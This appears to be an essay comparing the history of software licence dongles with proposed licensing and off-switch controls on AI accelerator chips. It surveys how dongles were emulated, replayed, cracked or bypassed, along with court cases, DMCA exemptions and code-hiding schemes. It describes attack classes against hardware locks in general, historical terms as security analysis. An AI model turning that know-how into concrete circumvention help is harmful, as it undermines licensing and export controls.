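# Licence Dongles and On-Chip Usage Controls for AI Accelerators: What the History of Emulation Predicts

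## Dongles, usage controls on chips, and how hardware locks fail

A licence dongle is a small hardware key that plugs into a computer. The program it protects checks for the key at start-up, and often again while running, and stops or drops to a restricted mode if the key is missing. The word goes back at least to 1981. Early dongles plugged into the serial and parallel ports of personal computers, and later ones used USB. Steinberg's audio program Cubase long required a USB key to open. Vendors used dongles because sealed electronics are much harder to copy than a file. But buyers of mass-market software resisted them, and small keys are easily lost or broken, so dongles came to be used mainly for expensive specialist programs for design, printing and sound.

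An on-chip usage control would put a similar condition on an AI accelerator, or AI chip, a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers still get some through. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed moving part of the enforcement onto the chip. A security module would block the chip from operating without a valid licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew from time to time. Other versions would count the computation a chip performs or report its location.

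The iPhone is an everyday example of a hardware usage control, with circuits that stop its owner from installing unauthorised applications. Intel On Demand is a closer parallel to licensing on AI chips, since customers buy a licence to unlock functions already present in their processor. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, cite it as a licensing system already in commercial use. Such controls are less developed for AI chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, graded twenty mechanisms by readiness and put on-chip metering and hardware off-switches among those that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

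Most chip security protects an owner against outsiders, but the person trying to defeat a usage control may be the chip's own user, as O'Gara and colleagues observe. Dongles are a useful comparison because their makers have faced the same problem from the start. Attackers eventually copied, emulated or bypassed most of the well-documented dongle designs, and critics of on-chip controls expect the same to happen again.

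### Signatures, nonces, secure boot and attestation

Modern dongles and the proposed chip controls use the same few techniques. One is the digital signature, a number computed from a message and a secret private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. In the licensing scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the licence provider signs each licence, and the chip checks the signature with a public key stored in memory that nobody can rewrite. The chip therefore holds no secret that would let its owner forge a licence.

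A nonce is a number used once. If a checker always sends the same question, an attacker can record the right answer and replay it indefinitely. Including a fresh random number in each question makes recorded answers useless. Engineers call this exchange challenge and response, and it depends on nobody being able to predict the number. *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996), a survey of weaknesses in smartcards and similar chips, mentions a card whose random number generator produced almost nothing but ones under slightly abnormal conditions. Without a connection between the provider and the chip, a counter can do a similar job. The provider numbers its licences in sequence and the chip rejects old numbers, so nobody can use the same licence twice.

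A device with secure boot verifies the maker's signature on its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, before running it, and does not start if the signature is wrong. Many personal computers have this feature. A usage control written in firmware needs secure boot because otherwise the owner could load different firmware that lacks the control.

In attestation, the device instead sends a distant checker a signed report of its identity and the software it is running. The report includes the checker's nonce to prove that it is fresh. Here the device does hold a valuable secret, the private key it signs with. An owner who read the key out could load it onto a second chip and have that chip answer in its place, so O'Gara and colleagues require keys that owners cannot read for any location check that relies on signed answers.

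Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, already has secure boot, attestation and secret keys fused in at manufacture. But Nvidia designed these features for cloud customers who share machines, and Ansari cites a warning from the research organisation RAND that they do not protect the chip's own operation against physical attack.

### Seven classes of attack

The easiest way past a hardware lock is often to *remove the check*. A program that looks for a key and gets a yes-or-no answer must act on that answer somewhere in its code, and anyone who alters that code no longer needs the key. This defeats designs that assume the owner cannot modify the program. On a chip, the equivalent attack is to alter the firmware. An attacker can also leave the check in place and *replay or emulate the answers*, either by playing back recorded ones or by building an emulator, which is software or hardware that responds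 as the genuine device would. This defeats designs that assume only the genuine device can produce those answers. Using one licence twice, or on many chips, is the same kind of attack.

*Extracting a key* means getting the secret key out of the device. An emulator that contains the key can answer even fresh challenges correctly, so nonces no longer prevent emulation.

*Exploiting a flaw in firmware or protocol* means attacking an unmodified lock with operations whose combined effect its designers did not foresee. A European signals security agency had described a Dallas Semiconductor chip, used in payment terminals and pay-TV equipment, as the most secure processor on general sale. Working in a student laboratory, Kuhn extracted the secrets from systems built on it in less than three months, using an ordinary computer and about $300 of special equipment. The weakness lay in how the parts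 fitted together, so he did not have to break the physical shielding or the cipher. Anderson and Kuhn considered this normal, judging that the great majority of real security failures come from simple blunders in design, construction and operation.

*Injecting a fault* means physically disturbing a chip so that it makes an error during a security check. This breaks the designer's assumption that the circuit will always execute its instructions correctly. Sensors can catch abnormal conditions, but they can also raise false alarms. One family of smartcard processors had a sensor that raised so many in ordinary use that the card's operating system stopped relying on it. False alarms could be a bigger problem in a data centre. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a rate that looks tiny for one chip could still disrupt training on a cluster of thousands.

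*Altering the circuit* goes further and changes a chip's wiring after manufacture, for instance to disconnect the part that guards a secret. In 1996 the equipment cost several million dollars, though attackers with small budgets could rent time on it, and prices have since come down. But smaller features and extra layers of metal make the right spot harder to find. A lock that depends on a single spot is the most exposed, so *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small checks across the chip.

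Attackers can avoid all this work by *using insiders or the supply chain*. An employee can leak the key that signs licences, or someone at the design firm, the foundry or the packaging plant can plant a back door in the chip. Ansari considers states a more serious threat when they plant back doors than when they attack finished chips in a laboratory.

### One lock or every lock

The most important distinction in this subject is between a class break, which defeats every unit of a design with little extra work, and a per-device attack, which must be repeated on each unit, with a new risk of ruining the hardware each time. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2016) illustrates the difference with door locks in *Class Breaks*. Someone who picks a mechanical lock has opened one door and must start again at the next, while someone who finds a design flaw in an electronic hotel lock can make a card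 that opens every door of that kind and pass the method on to people with no skill.

Whether an attack defeats one device or many often depends on what the devices share. Taking a chip apart is slow, but if every chip holds the same key, an attacker only has to do it once. Anderson and Kuhn therefore advised engineers to design systems that would survive the loss of a moderate number of devices. Ansari argues that even states could not defeat AI chips in bulk by physical means, because editing or probing thousands of them one by one is economically implausible. That argument holds only if nothing extracted from one chip can be used to defeat the others.

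| Class of attack | How far one success reaches |
|---|---|
| Removing the check | Every copy of the same program or firmware, if other devices will run the altered version |
| Replaying or emulating answers | Everyone with the emulator, unless each licence or device has answers of its own |
| Extracting a key | Every device that shares the key; one device if the key is unique |
| Exploiting a flaw in firmware or protocol | Every unit of the design, until the maker repairs it |
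| Injecting a fault | One unit at a time, unless it exposes a shared secret |
| Altering the circuit | One unit at a time, unless it exposes a shared secret |
| Using insiders or the supply chain | A whole production run, or every chip that accepts a leaked signing key |

Class breaks also become less useful over time. A maker can patch firmware, and can force users to install the patch if the chip will not run without it, though a patch cannot fix a fault in the silicon. AI chips are also replaced quickly. O'Gara and colleagues assume a working life of about three years, or a new generation every two years, and point out that attackers would have to start over each time if the maker fixes the old vulnerabilities.

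### Vaults, alarms and paint

Weingart's 2000 IBM survey, *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, compares tamper-resistant devices to bank vaults, because their tough materials slow an intruder down. It compares tamper-responsive devices to burglar alarms, because they detect an intrusion and act on it, commonly by erasing their secrets. Tamper-evident devices only leave signs of an intrusion for an inspector to find later. For example, a device might be coated in white paint that bleeds red when scratched.

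If a device is only tamper-resistant, an intruder who hides the traces may steal its secret without the owner noticing. A tamper-responsive device usually needs power to detect tampering while the equipment is off. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of add-on controls for AI chips, suggests that tamper-evident housings could be faster and simpler to develop, since they probably need neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism. Evidence of tampering is useless unless someone looks for it, so Weingart insists on regular audits.

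People use the word "tamper-proof" loosely for hardware. O'Gara and colleagues reserve it for measures that no relevant attacker has the skill and money to defeat, so whether a device qualifies depends on its attackers as well as its design.

### Who attacks, and whether they mind being caught

IBM engineers published the classic ranking of attackers in 1991, and Anderson and Kuhn based their argument on it. Class I attackers, the *clever outsiders*, are often very intelligent but know little about the inside of the system and have only moderately sophisticated equipment. They tend to exploit a weakness that already exists. A Class I attack broke the Dallas chip. Class II attackers, the *knowledgeable insiders*, have specialised training, good instruments and potential access to most of the system. Class III attackers, the *funded organisations*, can assemble teams of specialists, buy the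 most advanced tools and recruit insiders. *Tamper Resistance*, a short report of Kuhn's talk by USENIX, the computing association that hosted it, gives rough budgets for the better-equipped attackers of up to $50,000, up to $1 million, and more than $1 million.

An attacker's resources matter less if the attacker never gets time alone with the device. In the 1990s, a service engineer could have disabled a bank's security module on one visit and extracted its keys on the next. This did not much trouble the banks, because they kept the modules in supervised computer rooms. Pay-TV subscribers, by contrast, had their cards at home and could get several. Anderson and Kuhn concluded that a designer can only impose cost and delay on a Class III opponent with that kind of access, and a senior official at a military agency agreed. The only devices Anderson and Kuhn knew of that engineers had built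 to withstand such an opponent came from nuclear arms control. One was a seismic sensor for verifying test bans. Its makers sealed it in a steel tube and set it in a concrete-filled drill hole, and it was also subject to random inspections.

The IBM ranking does not account for how much an attacker fears discovery. CNAS does so with three settings, which O'Gara and colleagues adopt. In a *minimally adversarial* setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a *covertly adversarial* setting, they will spend substantial resources but want to avoid discovery. In an *openly adversarial* setting, they will spend very heavily and do not care whether they are discovered. A cloud company with a reputation to protect probably belongs in one of the first two settings, and a government that admits no inspectors probably belongs in the third.

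The setting largely determines which protection is worth having. CNAS considers tamper-evidence a promising next step for AI chips, and possibly sufficient where the chips can be inspected occasionally. Ansari proposes a similar standard, under which cheating should cost companies and non-state groups more than complying, and should leave traces when a state does it. The requirement for states works only if the state minds the traces being found.

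### When one record predicts another

The history of dongles is evidence about AI chips only to the extent that the chips share the features that decided whether dongles worked. One of these, unsupervised access, is present wherever a buyer keeps the chips on its own premises, but others are less certain. A simple dongle guards a program that runs on the customer's computer, so attackers can target the program as well as the dongle. A control inside an AI chip would guard the chip's own arithmetic, and there may be no outside program to alter. A cracked program can also be copied for free, whereas someone who defeats the lock on a chip still has only the chips they bought. However, defeating the lock on AI chips would be more valuable, and a state may want to do it.

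For each class of attack, a prediction therefore requires identifying the assumption that failed in the dongle, checking whether the chip design relies on the same assumption, and working out how many chips one successful attack would unlock.

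## Dongles that only answer questions, and the trade in emulators

The first dongles did little more than store a code for a program to read. Wordcraft, a British word processor for the Commodore PET, an early personal computer, may have been the first program to come with one. Neatorama's *Wacky Anti-Piracy Methods of Yore* (2009), a blog post based on an article by Royal Pingdom, dates it to 1980 and describes a block of two cubic inches that plugged into the port for an external cassette recorder. Sellam Ismail of the Vintage Computer Festival, in a request to other collectors for a copy, dated the program to about 1978 or 1979 and said Peter Dowson and Mike Lake wrote it. A PET dongle that survives in Canada does not settle the date, because its catalogue entry, the University of Waterloo Computer Museum's *Commodore PET/SuperPET security dongle*, gives neither a program nor a year.

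The Home Computer Course, a magazine for beginners from the early 1980s, described the usual design. The dongle was about the size of a matchbox and contained a short pattern of ones and zeros, burnt into a memory chip. The program read the pattern at frequent intervals and stopped if it was wrong. Some publishers gave each dongle its own code and matched a copy of the program to it. Makers usually set the electronics in solid resin to keep people out, but any program could read the code. The magazine described only two ways to make illegal copies, which were to forge the dongle or to rewrite the program without the parts that checked it. It considered both possible but beyond most home programmers.

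### A dongle that always gave the same number

At least one dongle of this simple kind was still in daily use in 2026. In *Defeating a 40-year-old copy protection dongle*, Dmitry Brant (2026) describes helping a friend's accounting firm move its records to newer software from a package it had relied on for four decades. The firm ran the package on a Windows 98 computer, and none of the accounting tools worked without a dongle in the parallel port, the socket that printers once used. Brant copied the entire disk and simulated the old computer on a modern one, but the programs would not run there without the dongle either.

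The dongle's worn label pointed to Software Security Inc of Stamford, Connecticut, which exhibited at computer graphics conferences in the early 1990s and held several patents on software protection. The dongle had come with the compiler that turned the package's source code, written in an old business language called RPG, into runnable programs. The compiler would not work without the dongle, and it inserted the same check into every program it produced.

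Brant found that the check took no input. It exchanged signals with the dongle for several seconds, but nothing in the exchange could differ between runs, so it always ended in the same number. Once he had that number, the software no longer needed the dongle. He worked only on the program and did not have to copy the device. Because the check was identical in every program, his discovery worked for all of them, including any the compiler might produce in future.

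Brant suspects that the compiler's makers may not have used the dongle properly, as it could perhaps have done more than return a constant. If so, their approach was common. *Assessment of Dongle-based Software Copy Protection Combined with Additional Protection Methods* (Liutkevicius, Vrubliauskas and Kazanavicius, 2011) reports that publishers usually just identify the dongle and check a secret value in its memory. Used this way, a capable dongle protects software hardly better than the resin block of the early 1980s.

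### The AutoCAD lock and the recorded answer

If a dongle always gives the same answer, someone copying it needs to see that answer only once. The obvious improvement is to vary the question, as the makers of AutoCAD, a drawing program for architects and engineers, did in the 1980s. The case about their lock, *Autodesk Inc v Dyason*, went twice to the High Court of Australia. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes the second judgment, from 1993, which describes the lock in unusual detail.

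An AutoCAD package cost about $5,200 and included one lock. Customers could copy the disks freely, but the program needed the lock to run, so they could use only one copy at a time. Every few seconds, a component of the program called Widget C sent the lock a challenge as electrical impulses, and the lock sent back a different string of ones and zeros. Widget C compared the reply with a table of correct answers and stopped AutoCAD if the reply was wrong. The table took up 127 bits, or 16 bytes, of Widget C's 20,000 to 30,000 bytes.

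One of the defendants, Kelly, recorded the signals from a genuine lock and stored them in a memory chip inside his own device. He and his partners sold it as the Auto Key lock for about $500, less than a tenth of the price of the package. According to *Autodesk Inc v Dyason*, a 1992 note in the *Sydney Law Review*, Kelly had neither dismantled the original lock nor seen the program's code. The judges at first instance and on the first appeal considered the technology inside the two devices completely different, but AutoCAD worked with either because both gave the same replies.

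This was a replay attack, and it was easy because Widget C had a very small stock of challenges.

### What HASP, Sentinel and Hardlock added

Among the best-known dongles of the 1990s and 2000s were the HASP and Hardlock families, sold by the Israeli company Aladdin, and the Sentinel family, sold by the American company Rainbow Technologies. According to *Software Protection*, a lecture by the University of Arizona computer scientist Collberg (2014), a HASP contained a small memory, a clock with a battery, a counter, a password, a unique identifier, a pseudo-random number generator, and an encryption engine with a built-in key.

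The memory, clock and counter allowed publishers to sell limited licences. MGE UPS Systems, a manufacturer of backup power supplies, protected its servicing software with dongles that each had an expiry date, a maximum number of uses and a unique password (the brand is unknown, and the details come from a 2010 court opinion that the law firm ZwillGen (2010) filed in another case). But a program has to send the password to read the data stored in a dongle, and the dongle then sends the data back, so someone who can observe the program can learn both. Stored memory was harder to copy than a constant code mainly because it held more data.

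A keyed answer is harder to copy, because the dongle computes it from the question with a secret key that never leaves the device. Seeing one answer doesn't help an attacker predict the next. But the program has to check the answer, and there are two common ways to do this. The publisher can put the same key in the program so that it can compute the answer itself, but then an attacker can look for the key on the user's computer. Or the publisher can send a dongle a list of questions in advance and store its answers in the program. This keeps the key safe, but the program can only use the questions on that list.

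Suppose the list has 200 questions, each with an 8-byte answer, for a total of 1,600 bytes of answers. An emulator that stores those answers with their questions will work with that program indefinitely. This is true however strong the dongle's algorithm is, because even the best cipher protects only the answers to questions the program never asks. If the program picks questions from its list at random, an observer will see all 200 after nearly 1,200 checks on average, which takes about an hour at one check every three seconds. A publisher can reserve some questions for seldom-used functions, so that an emulator seems to work and then fails months later. The missing answers are still on the list inside the program, though, and the emulator's maker can add them.

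Publishers could also use the encryption engine to make the dongle harder to leave out. If a program only compares an answer with a stored value, an attacker can remove the comparison. If the dongle decodes something the program needs, such as a block of figures for a calculation, removing the comparison is not enough, because the program still lacks the figures. An attacker can still record the decoded figures and reuse them, because they are the same every time.

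An encrypted wrapper extends the idea to the whole program. The publisher passes the finished program through a tool that encrypts it and attaches a small loader, which needs the dongle to decrypt it. A copied file is useless without the dongle, and the publisher can add the wrapper without changing the program's code. But an ordinary processor can only execute decrypted instructions, so the program must be readable in the computer's memory while it runs. Someone with a working dongle can copy it from memory and distribute the copy to people without one.

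Later models replaced the makers' private algorithms with published ciphers, such as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). This made it harder to build an emulator that computes the answer to any question, which requires the algorithm and the key. Secret ciphers designed in-house have often proved weak, whereas nobody has found a practical way to break AES itself. But replaying a table of recorded answers works just as well against AES, and so does altering the program.

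Liutkevicius and colleagues at Kaunas University of Technology in Lithuania measured how little encrypting the connection helps. They used a commercial USB dongle with a unique identifier and 128 bytes of memory. They wrote a small program that checked for the dongle, in three programming languages, and timed how long it took to make each version run without it, using methods open to an inexperienced attacker. They then added obfuscation, which rewrites a program to make it hard for people to follow, and finally commercial wrappers.

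| Added protection | C++ version | C# version | Java version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 10 minutes | about 5 minutes | about 5 minutes |
| Obfuscation | not tested | about 3 and 8 minutes, with two different tools | about 7 minutes |
| Wrapper | about 15 minutes | not broken | not tested |

Obfuscation made almost no difference, because it disguised the program's own logic but not its calls to the dongle. Wrappers did better, and one version withstood every general tool the team tried. They expected that someone with the right knowledge could break it, but did not demonstrate this.

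These times are a lower limit. The team wrote the program they attacked, so they knew what to look for, and it did nothing except check for a dongle. A large commercial program might check for its dongle in hundreds of places. Collberg advises publishers to do roughly this, disguising the real calls and scattering bogus ones among them. Some dongle vendors also advise making many calls at random moments. Liutkevicius and colleagues dismiss this advice because they think it would delay an attacker by only a few minutes, though they allow that the attack could take a few hours in extreme cases. Their experiment did not test the advice on a program of realistic size.

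The table of recorded answers fails only when a program has too many possible questions to record. Fresh random questions of 8 bytes are enough, because a complete table of 8-byte answers would take up about 150 billion gigabytes. If the dongle also signs its answers, the program needs only a public key to check them, so it contains no secret to find. This removes both weaknesses of the keyed answer. Designers of licences for AI chips also combine random questions with signed answers, but they put the check inside the chip.

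On an ordinary computer, the user can still alter the program that checks the signature, however good the signature is. The Kaunas team removed checks without needing to know how the dongle worked. Publishers who wanted stronger protection from a dongle therefore had to move part of the program into it. Liutkevicius and colleagues thought such dongles were promising but did not test any.

### Sellers and buyers of emulators

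By 2014 anyone could order an emulator. Collberg's lecture reproduces an advertisement from a seller's website for software emulators of HASP4, HASP HL, Sentinel SuperPro, Hardlock and any other protection, all guaranteed to be perfect. The seller based prices on the type of protection, not the price of the program, and promised that they would be very low by comparison.

That pricing is consistent with a seller who had broken each dongle family once and was reusing the work. The advertisement also asked customers to write in with the name of their program and offered each a personal quotation, so some work probably remained for every order. HASPs in the same family had the same circuits but different passwords and memory contents, so a general emulator would still need each program's data. Breaking a family was therefore only partly a class break, as the previous section uses the term, because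 each further program still took a little work to attack.

The advertisement is a sales pitch, and the lecture does not report whether the products worked. Nobody seems to have published figures for the number of sellers, their sales or their prices, except for the price of the Auto Key lock. Its buyers were probably firms with more draughtsmen than licences. Autodesk sold extra locks only with a complete new package, so a firm with one licence and ten draughtsmen could save most of the cost of nine packages by buying Auto Key locks instead.

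Other buyers had paid for their software but could not use it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Recommendation of the Register of Copyrights* (2003), which considered whether American law should let such people bypass their dongles, includes evidence of four cases of faulty dongles that the owners could not reasonably get repaired or replaced. One owner had paid $12,000 for a program that would not run, and the software company sent the owner to a dealer who did not answer the telephone. An ambulance company's system crashed whenever it opened a dial-up connection, and the software company and the dongle's manufacturer had known of the problem for about two years without solving it. An English publisher stopped supplying the software that its dongle needed and offered an American customer only an expensive upgrade. Another owner had waited three months for a replacement.

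When the publisher was still in business, a new dongle sometimes cost as much as the program. Collberg adds that a dongle with a battery will eventually need replacing, and that anyone who loses a dongle has to ask the publisher for another.

Joseph Montoro, who gave evidence for an exemption, presented a letter from a client, the Nebraska Service Center of the Immigration and Naturalization Service. Some of its dongles had failed, and their manufacturer no longer existed. An analyst there wrote that if the dongles had stopped working, the production of travel documents would have halted indefinitely, and that switching to other software would have taken a prohibitive amount of time and training. An organisation in this position wants a substitute for its dongle before the dongle fails, but the same emulator would work equally well for an unlicensed user.

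### The law on getting round a dongle

In the Auto Key case, Autodesk had no law against circumvention to rely on, so it argued that the defendants had infringed its copyright. The High Court of Australia found in its favour in February 1992, holding that the 127-bit table was a substantial part of Widget C and that Kelly, who had never seen the table, had copied it indirectly by recording the lock's replies. The defendants asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that the table was data, not instructions, and so not part of a computer program protected by copyright. A majority refused in 1993. Chief Justice Mason, dissenting, was inclined to think it arguable that they had not infringed copyright.

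The *Sydney Law Review* note questioned whether a random selection of 127 ones and zeros involved enough skill or effort to deserve copyright. It also observed that the ruling might have gone differently if Kelly had built the replies into wiring instead of storing them in memory. Autodesk won because its program contained a list of the right answers. If the program had used a public key to check signed answers, which is a much stronger design, an emulator would have had no list to copy.

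In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) forbids anyone to circumvent a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It defines circumvention to include avoiding, bypassing, removing or deactivating the measure without the copyright owner's authority. The ban took effect on 28 October 2000, the day after the U.S. Copyright Office (2000) published the first list of exemptions. A separate provision forbids trade in circumvention tools, and the exemptions do not apply to it. An exemption may therefore allow the owner of a dongle that no longer works to bypass it, but it does not allow a company to sell the tools for doing so.

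The exemptions last three years, and the Copyright Office considers each one from scratch. The first, in 2000, covered computer programs and other literary works whose access controls failed because of malfunction, damage or obsolescence. In 2003 the Office recommended a narrower version, limited to programs with obsolete dongles that prevent access because of malfunction or damage. A dongle counted as obsolete if its owner could not reasonably get a replacement or repair on the market. The Library of Congress adopted this wording in October 2003, and the Office recommended the dongle class again in its *Recommendation of the Register of Copyrights* (2006 and 2010).

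The Office narrowed the wording to exclude dongles that still worked, because any dongle might fail within three years and the exemption would then have covered all of them. This excluded the immigration office, the main example in Montoro's evidence, whose dongles had not yet failed. The Office had already refused in 2000 to cover lost dongles, because anyone can claim to have lost one and nobody can disprove it. Opponents of an exemption produced no evidence that the broad version had harmed them in its first three years, and the Office took this as a sign that the narrow version would do no harm either.

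The best-known American dongle case is MGE's suit against General Electric (GE). Some procedures on MGE's power supplies, including recalibration, required its software, and the software required a dongle. Power Maintenance International (PMI), which serviced several brands of equipment, had hired MGE for this work. Sometime before June 2000, a group of PMI's employees obtained a copy of the software from an unknown source. GE bought PMI in 2001, and MGE sued in December 2004. GE admitted to five uses of a cracked version, while MGE alleged 428.

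The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on the case twice. In July 2010 it held that merely bypassing a protection to view or use a program did not violate the ban, according to Loeb & Loeb's summary, *MGE UPS Systems, Inc. v. GE Consumer and Industrial, Inc* (2010). That would have removed most of the ban's force for dongles, which exist to control use. The U.S. government asked for a rehearing in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Rehearing* (2010), and the court withdrew its opinion. Its replacement opinion of 29 September 2010 reached the same result on narrower grounds. Somebody had circumvented MGE's dongle, but MGE had not shown that anyone at PMI or GE had done it. Using a program after someone else has removed its check is not circumvention, although it may infringe copyright.

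MGE did little better on copyright. It had sought more than $100 million, and the jury awarded about $4.6 million. The appeals court reversed the copyright award because MGE had offered only a chart of PMI's total revenue, even though only about 10% of PMI's power-supply business came from MGE machines. MGE also lost on the question of who had to prove the profits on its state-law claims, according to the summary in FindLaw's *MGE UPS Sys. Inc. v. GE Csmr. & Indus. Inc* (2010).

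The ruling concerned software that someone had permanently altered. An emulator leaves the program intact and bypasses the check every time it runs, so the court's distinction between circumventing the check and using the software afterwards may not protect a person who uses one. Either way, the DMCA is most useful against people who crack software or sell emulators, but a publisher has to find them first, and MGE never learned who had cracked its program.

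### How long the designs lasted

If an AI chip is in use for only about three years, a lock that resisted attack for that long would serve most of its purpose. It would therefore help to know how much time passed between the launch of each dongle design and the first working attack, but the historical record doesn't show this for most designs.

Some cases offer only partial evidence of how long a dongle lasted before it was defeated. The Auto Key lock existed by 1989, when the first Australian court ruled on it, but the judgment does not give the date when Autodesk introduced the original. In MGE's case, the court said only that hackers published general instructions for defeating dongles "years after" the company introduced its protection. For HASP, Sentinel and Hardlock, Collberg's advertisement shows only that someone was offering emulators by 2014. Particular models may have been defeated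 within months of their release or lasted a decade.

The longest and shortest survival times are the least informative. Brant's dongle went undefeated until 2026, but there is no sign that anyone had tried earlier, and he defeated it without special equipment. The programs in the Kaunas experiment lasted minutes, but the experimenters had written them in order to break them. Neither case involved a valuable product under sustained attack by strangers, which is the situation that matters for AI chips.

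Researchers have done little to fill the gap. Liutkevicius and colleagues found that studies evaluating dongles were rare. They cite a 2007 study in which Piazzalunga and colleagues modelled how long an attack would take. The model agreed fairly well with field tests, but they published few details of the tests. The known cases also come from litigants, hobbyists and emulator sellers, who all have a reason to talk about dongles that failed. A publisher whose dongle nobody had cracked had no reason to announce it and could not have been sure of it.

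## Dongles that run part of the program

Users could defeat ordinary dongles because they had the complete program on their own computers. In a stronger design, the publisher moves some of the program's functions into a secure chip in the dongle, and the chip runs them. The computer sends inputs to the chip and gets results back, but the user never sees the instructions. An attacker who deletes the calls to the dongle is left with a program that lacks those functions, and so has to reconstruct them.

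The idea is about as old as the dongle. In 1979, Robert Best patented a processor that would run enciphered programs, as copy protection for personal computers. *Hiding program slices for software security* (Zhang and Gupta, 2003) proposed splitting programs into open components for the user's machine and hidden components for a secure one. By 2011, Rockey and Keylok dongles could execute part of a program, as Liutkevicius and colleagues noted.

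The French company Thales, which sells the successors to the HASP, Hardlock and Sentinel keys, describes a current version in its manual *Enhancing Protection With "AppOnChip"*. The publisher's tool searches the finished program for suitable fragments, cuts them out, encrypts and signs them, and stores them with the program. When the program needs a fragment, it uploads the encrypted copy to the key, which decrypts it, runs it and returns the output. The key therefore doesn't need enough memory to hold all the hidden code at once.

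### What a protected program still reveals

The theory of this design starts with the computer scientist Oded Goldreich, who in 1987 considered a processor that nobody could look inside. Even if the processor encrypts everything it keeps in ordinary memory, an observer can see which locations it uses and in what order. If a program reads one location when a secret digit is 1 and another when it is 0, the observer learns the digit without decrypting anything. Goldreich (2003) describes the 1987 paper as introducing this problem and an efficient solution.

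The solution is to make the pattern of memory accesses independent of the data. Goldreich and Rafail Ostrovsky later merged their separate papers on the subject into one, published in 1996. An earlier version, *Software Protection and Simulation on Oblivious RAMs* (Goldreich and Ostrovsky 1995), calls a machine oblivious if its sequence of memory accesses looks equivalent for any two inputs with the same running time. It shows how to convert any program into an oblivious one that is slower by a factor that grows as a power of log *t*, where *t* is the number of steps the original program takes. It also shows that any method of this kind must slow the program by a factor that grows at least as fast as log *t*.

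For a program of about a million steps, log *t* to base 2 is about 20. Leaving aside constant factors, the program would run at least 20 times slower. If the overhead grew as the cube of the logarithm, it would run 8,000 times slower. *Is There an Oblivious RAM Lower Bound?* (Boyle and Naor, 2015) reported great progress in reducing this overhead and re-examined the proof that it has a minimum. But a publisher of drawing or audio software could not accept even a twentyfold slowdown across the whole program.

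Even full protection would not hide the answers, because the user needs them. If a hidden function multiplies a price by a fixed rate, anyone can work out the rate from one answer. If it has only a hundred possible inputs, anyone can try them all and store the results in a table. Under the theory, watching the chip work reveals nothing beyond the answers and the time they took.

### Copying a function from its answers

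O'Donnell, Suh and colleagues (2006), in *Memoization Attacks and Copy Protection in Partitioned Applications*, tested how far a table of recorded answers could replace hidden code. They assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the purpose of the code and sees only what goes in and out. Suppose the attacker has recorded *L* of *N* equally likely inputs, and the function returns σ values, each with κ possibilities. The chance of answering the next call correctly is

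P = L/N + (1 − L/N) × (1/κ)^σ

The first term covers inputs already in the table, and the second covers a lucky guess. With 1,000 inputs recorded out of a million, and a single output that can take 256 values, P is about 0.5%. The chance of getting two calls in a row right is about one in 40,000. The team argued that, under these assumptions, even an attacker with unlimited computing power could not do better than the table.

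Real programs use some inputs more often than others, which helps the attacker. The team simulated a secure processor running standard test programs, hid one routine at a time, recorded its answers on some files in a table, and then tried to use the table in place of the routine on other files. For a hidden routine of 11 instructions in the compression program Gzip, the table held the answers to 38% of the calls made for an unrelated file after one file had been recorded, and 97% after four. For a routine of 438 instructions, it held the answers to none of the 27 calls, however many files the team had recorded.

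A long routine was not necessarily safe from copying. In Parser, a program that analyses the grammar of English sentences, a complete replacement for one routine let the program work on much larger files than the one that had been recorded. That routine ran only while Parser loaded its dictionary, which was the same every time. A replacement needs to cover only what its user does with the program. If a hidden function raises numbers to any power but a customer only cubes them, a function that cubes is a sufficient copy.

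An attacker who understands the program would do better than the one in the experiment, because knowing what a routine is for makes the rest easier to guess. The Thales manual's advice follows the same reasoning. It recommends hiding many functions, and choosing ones that are essential to the program and process the user's data, since a replay attack can defeat functions whose data never change. Publishers should also avoid functions from an earlier release, because an attacker could take the code from there.

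### Blurry Box

The chip in a dongle is much slower than the computer it is plugged into. Thales warns in *Protecting With AppOnChip (NG Engine)* that hiding a time-critical function in the dongle can slow a program significantly. So publishers tend to hide little code there, and they have to leave out some of the functions that would be hardest to imitate.

Blurry Box, a scheme developed by two research institutes in Karlsruhe and the German dongle maker Wibu-Systems, is designed to get round this by running only a tiny part of the program in the dongle. Broadnax, Huber and colleagues describe it in *Towards Efficient Software Protection Obeying Kerckhoffs's Principle using Tamper-proof Hardware*, presented at a 2018 conference. The publisher divides the program into blocks and makes several variants of each, which give correct results for one range of inputs and wrong results for all others.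 In a program for structural engineers, for example, one variant might be correct for beams up to five metres long and another for longer ones.

The computer runs the variants at full speed, but the publisher encrypts each one with its own key, and only the dongle can unlock those keys. The dongle also runs the small function that chooses the next variant, so the user can't find out which inputs each variant covers. Some variants are traps that the program never uses. If anyone asks the dongle to unlock a trap, or any variant other than the one due next, the dongle locks itself and the user loses the licence.

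This stops an attacker from unlocking every variant in turn, but the attacker can still run the program normally and save each variant from memory as it appears. Broadnax and colleagues admit they cannot prevent this. They prove that no other strategy would collect more variants with the same number of calls to the dongle. In a large program, an attacker would have to try an impractical number of inputs to collect every variant.

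The proof assumes that the encryption is sound, that forging messages to the dongle is infeasible, and that nobody can extract the dongle's key. It also assumes that having some variants does not help anyone work out the others, which is the hardest condition to satisfy because it depends on the program. The team argues that an attacker with enough expertise to write the missing variants could write the whole program without breaking the protection. This argument is persuasive for specialist software but not for simple programs, and the team says the scheme cannot protect every program. Developers still had to help design the variants, although the team was trying to automate this.

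### The hacking contests

Wibu-Systems has repeatedly invited the public to break its products. The first contest for which it published a result ran for 285 days in 2001 and challenged people to break WIBU-KEY, its older dongle. According to Wibu-Systems' *Copy Protection WIBU-KEY*, nobody succeeded.

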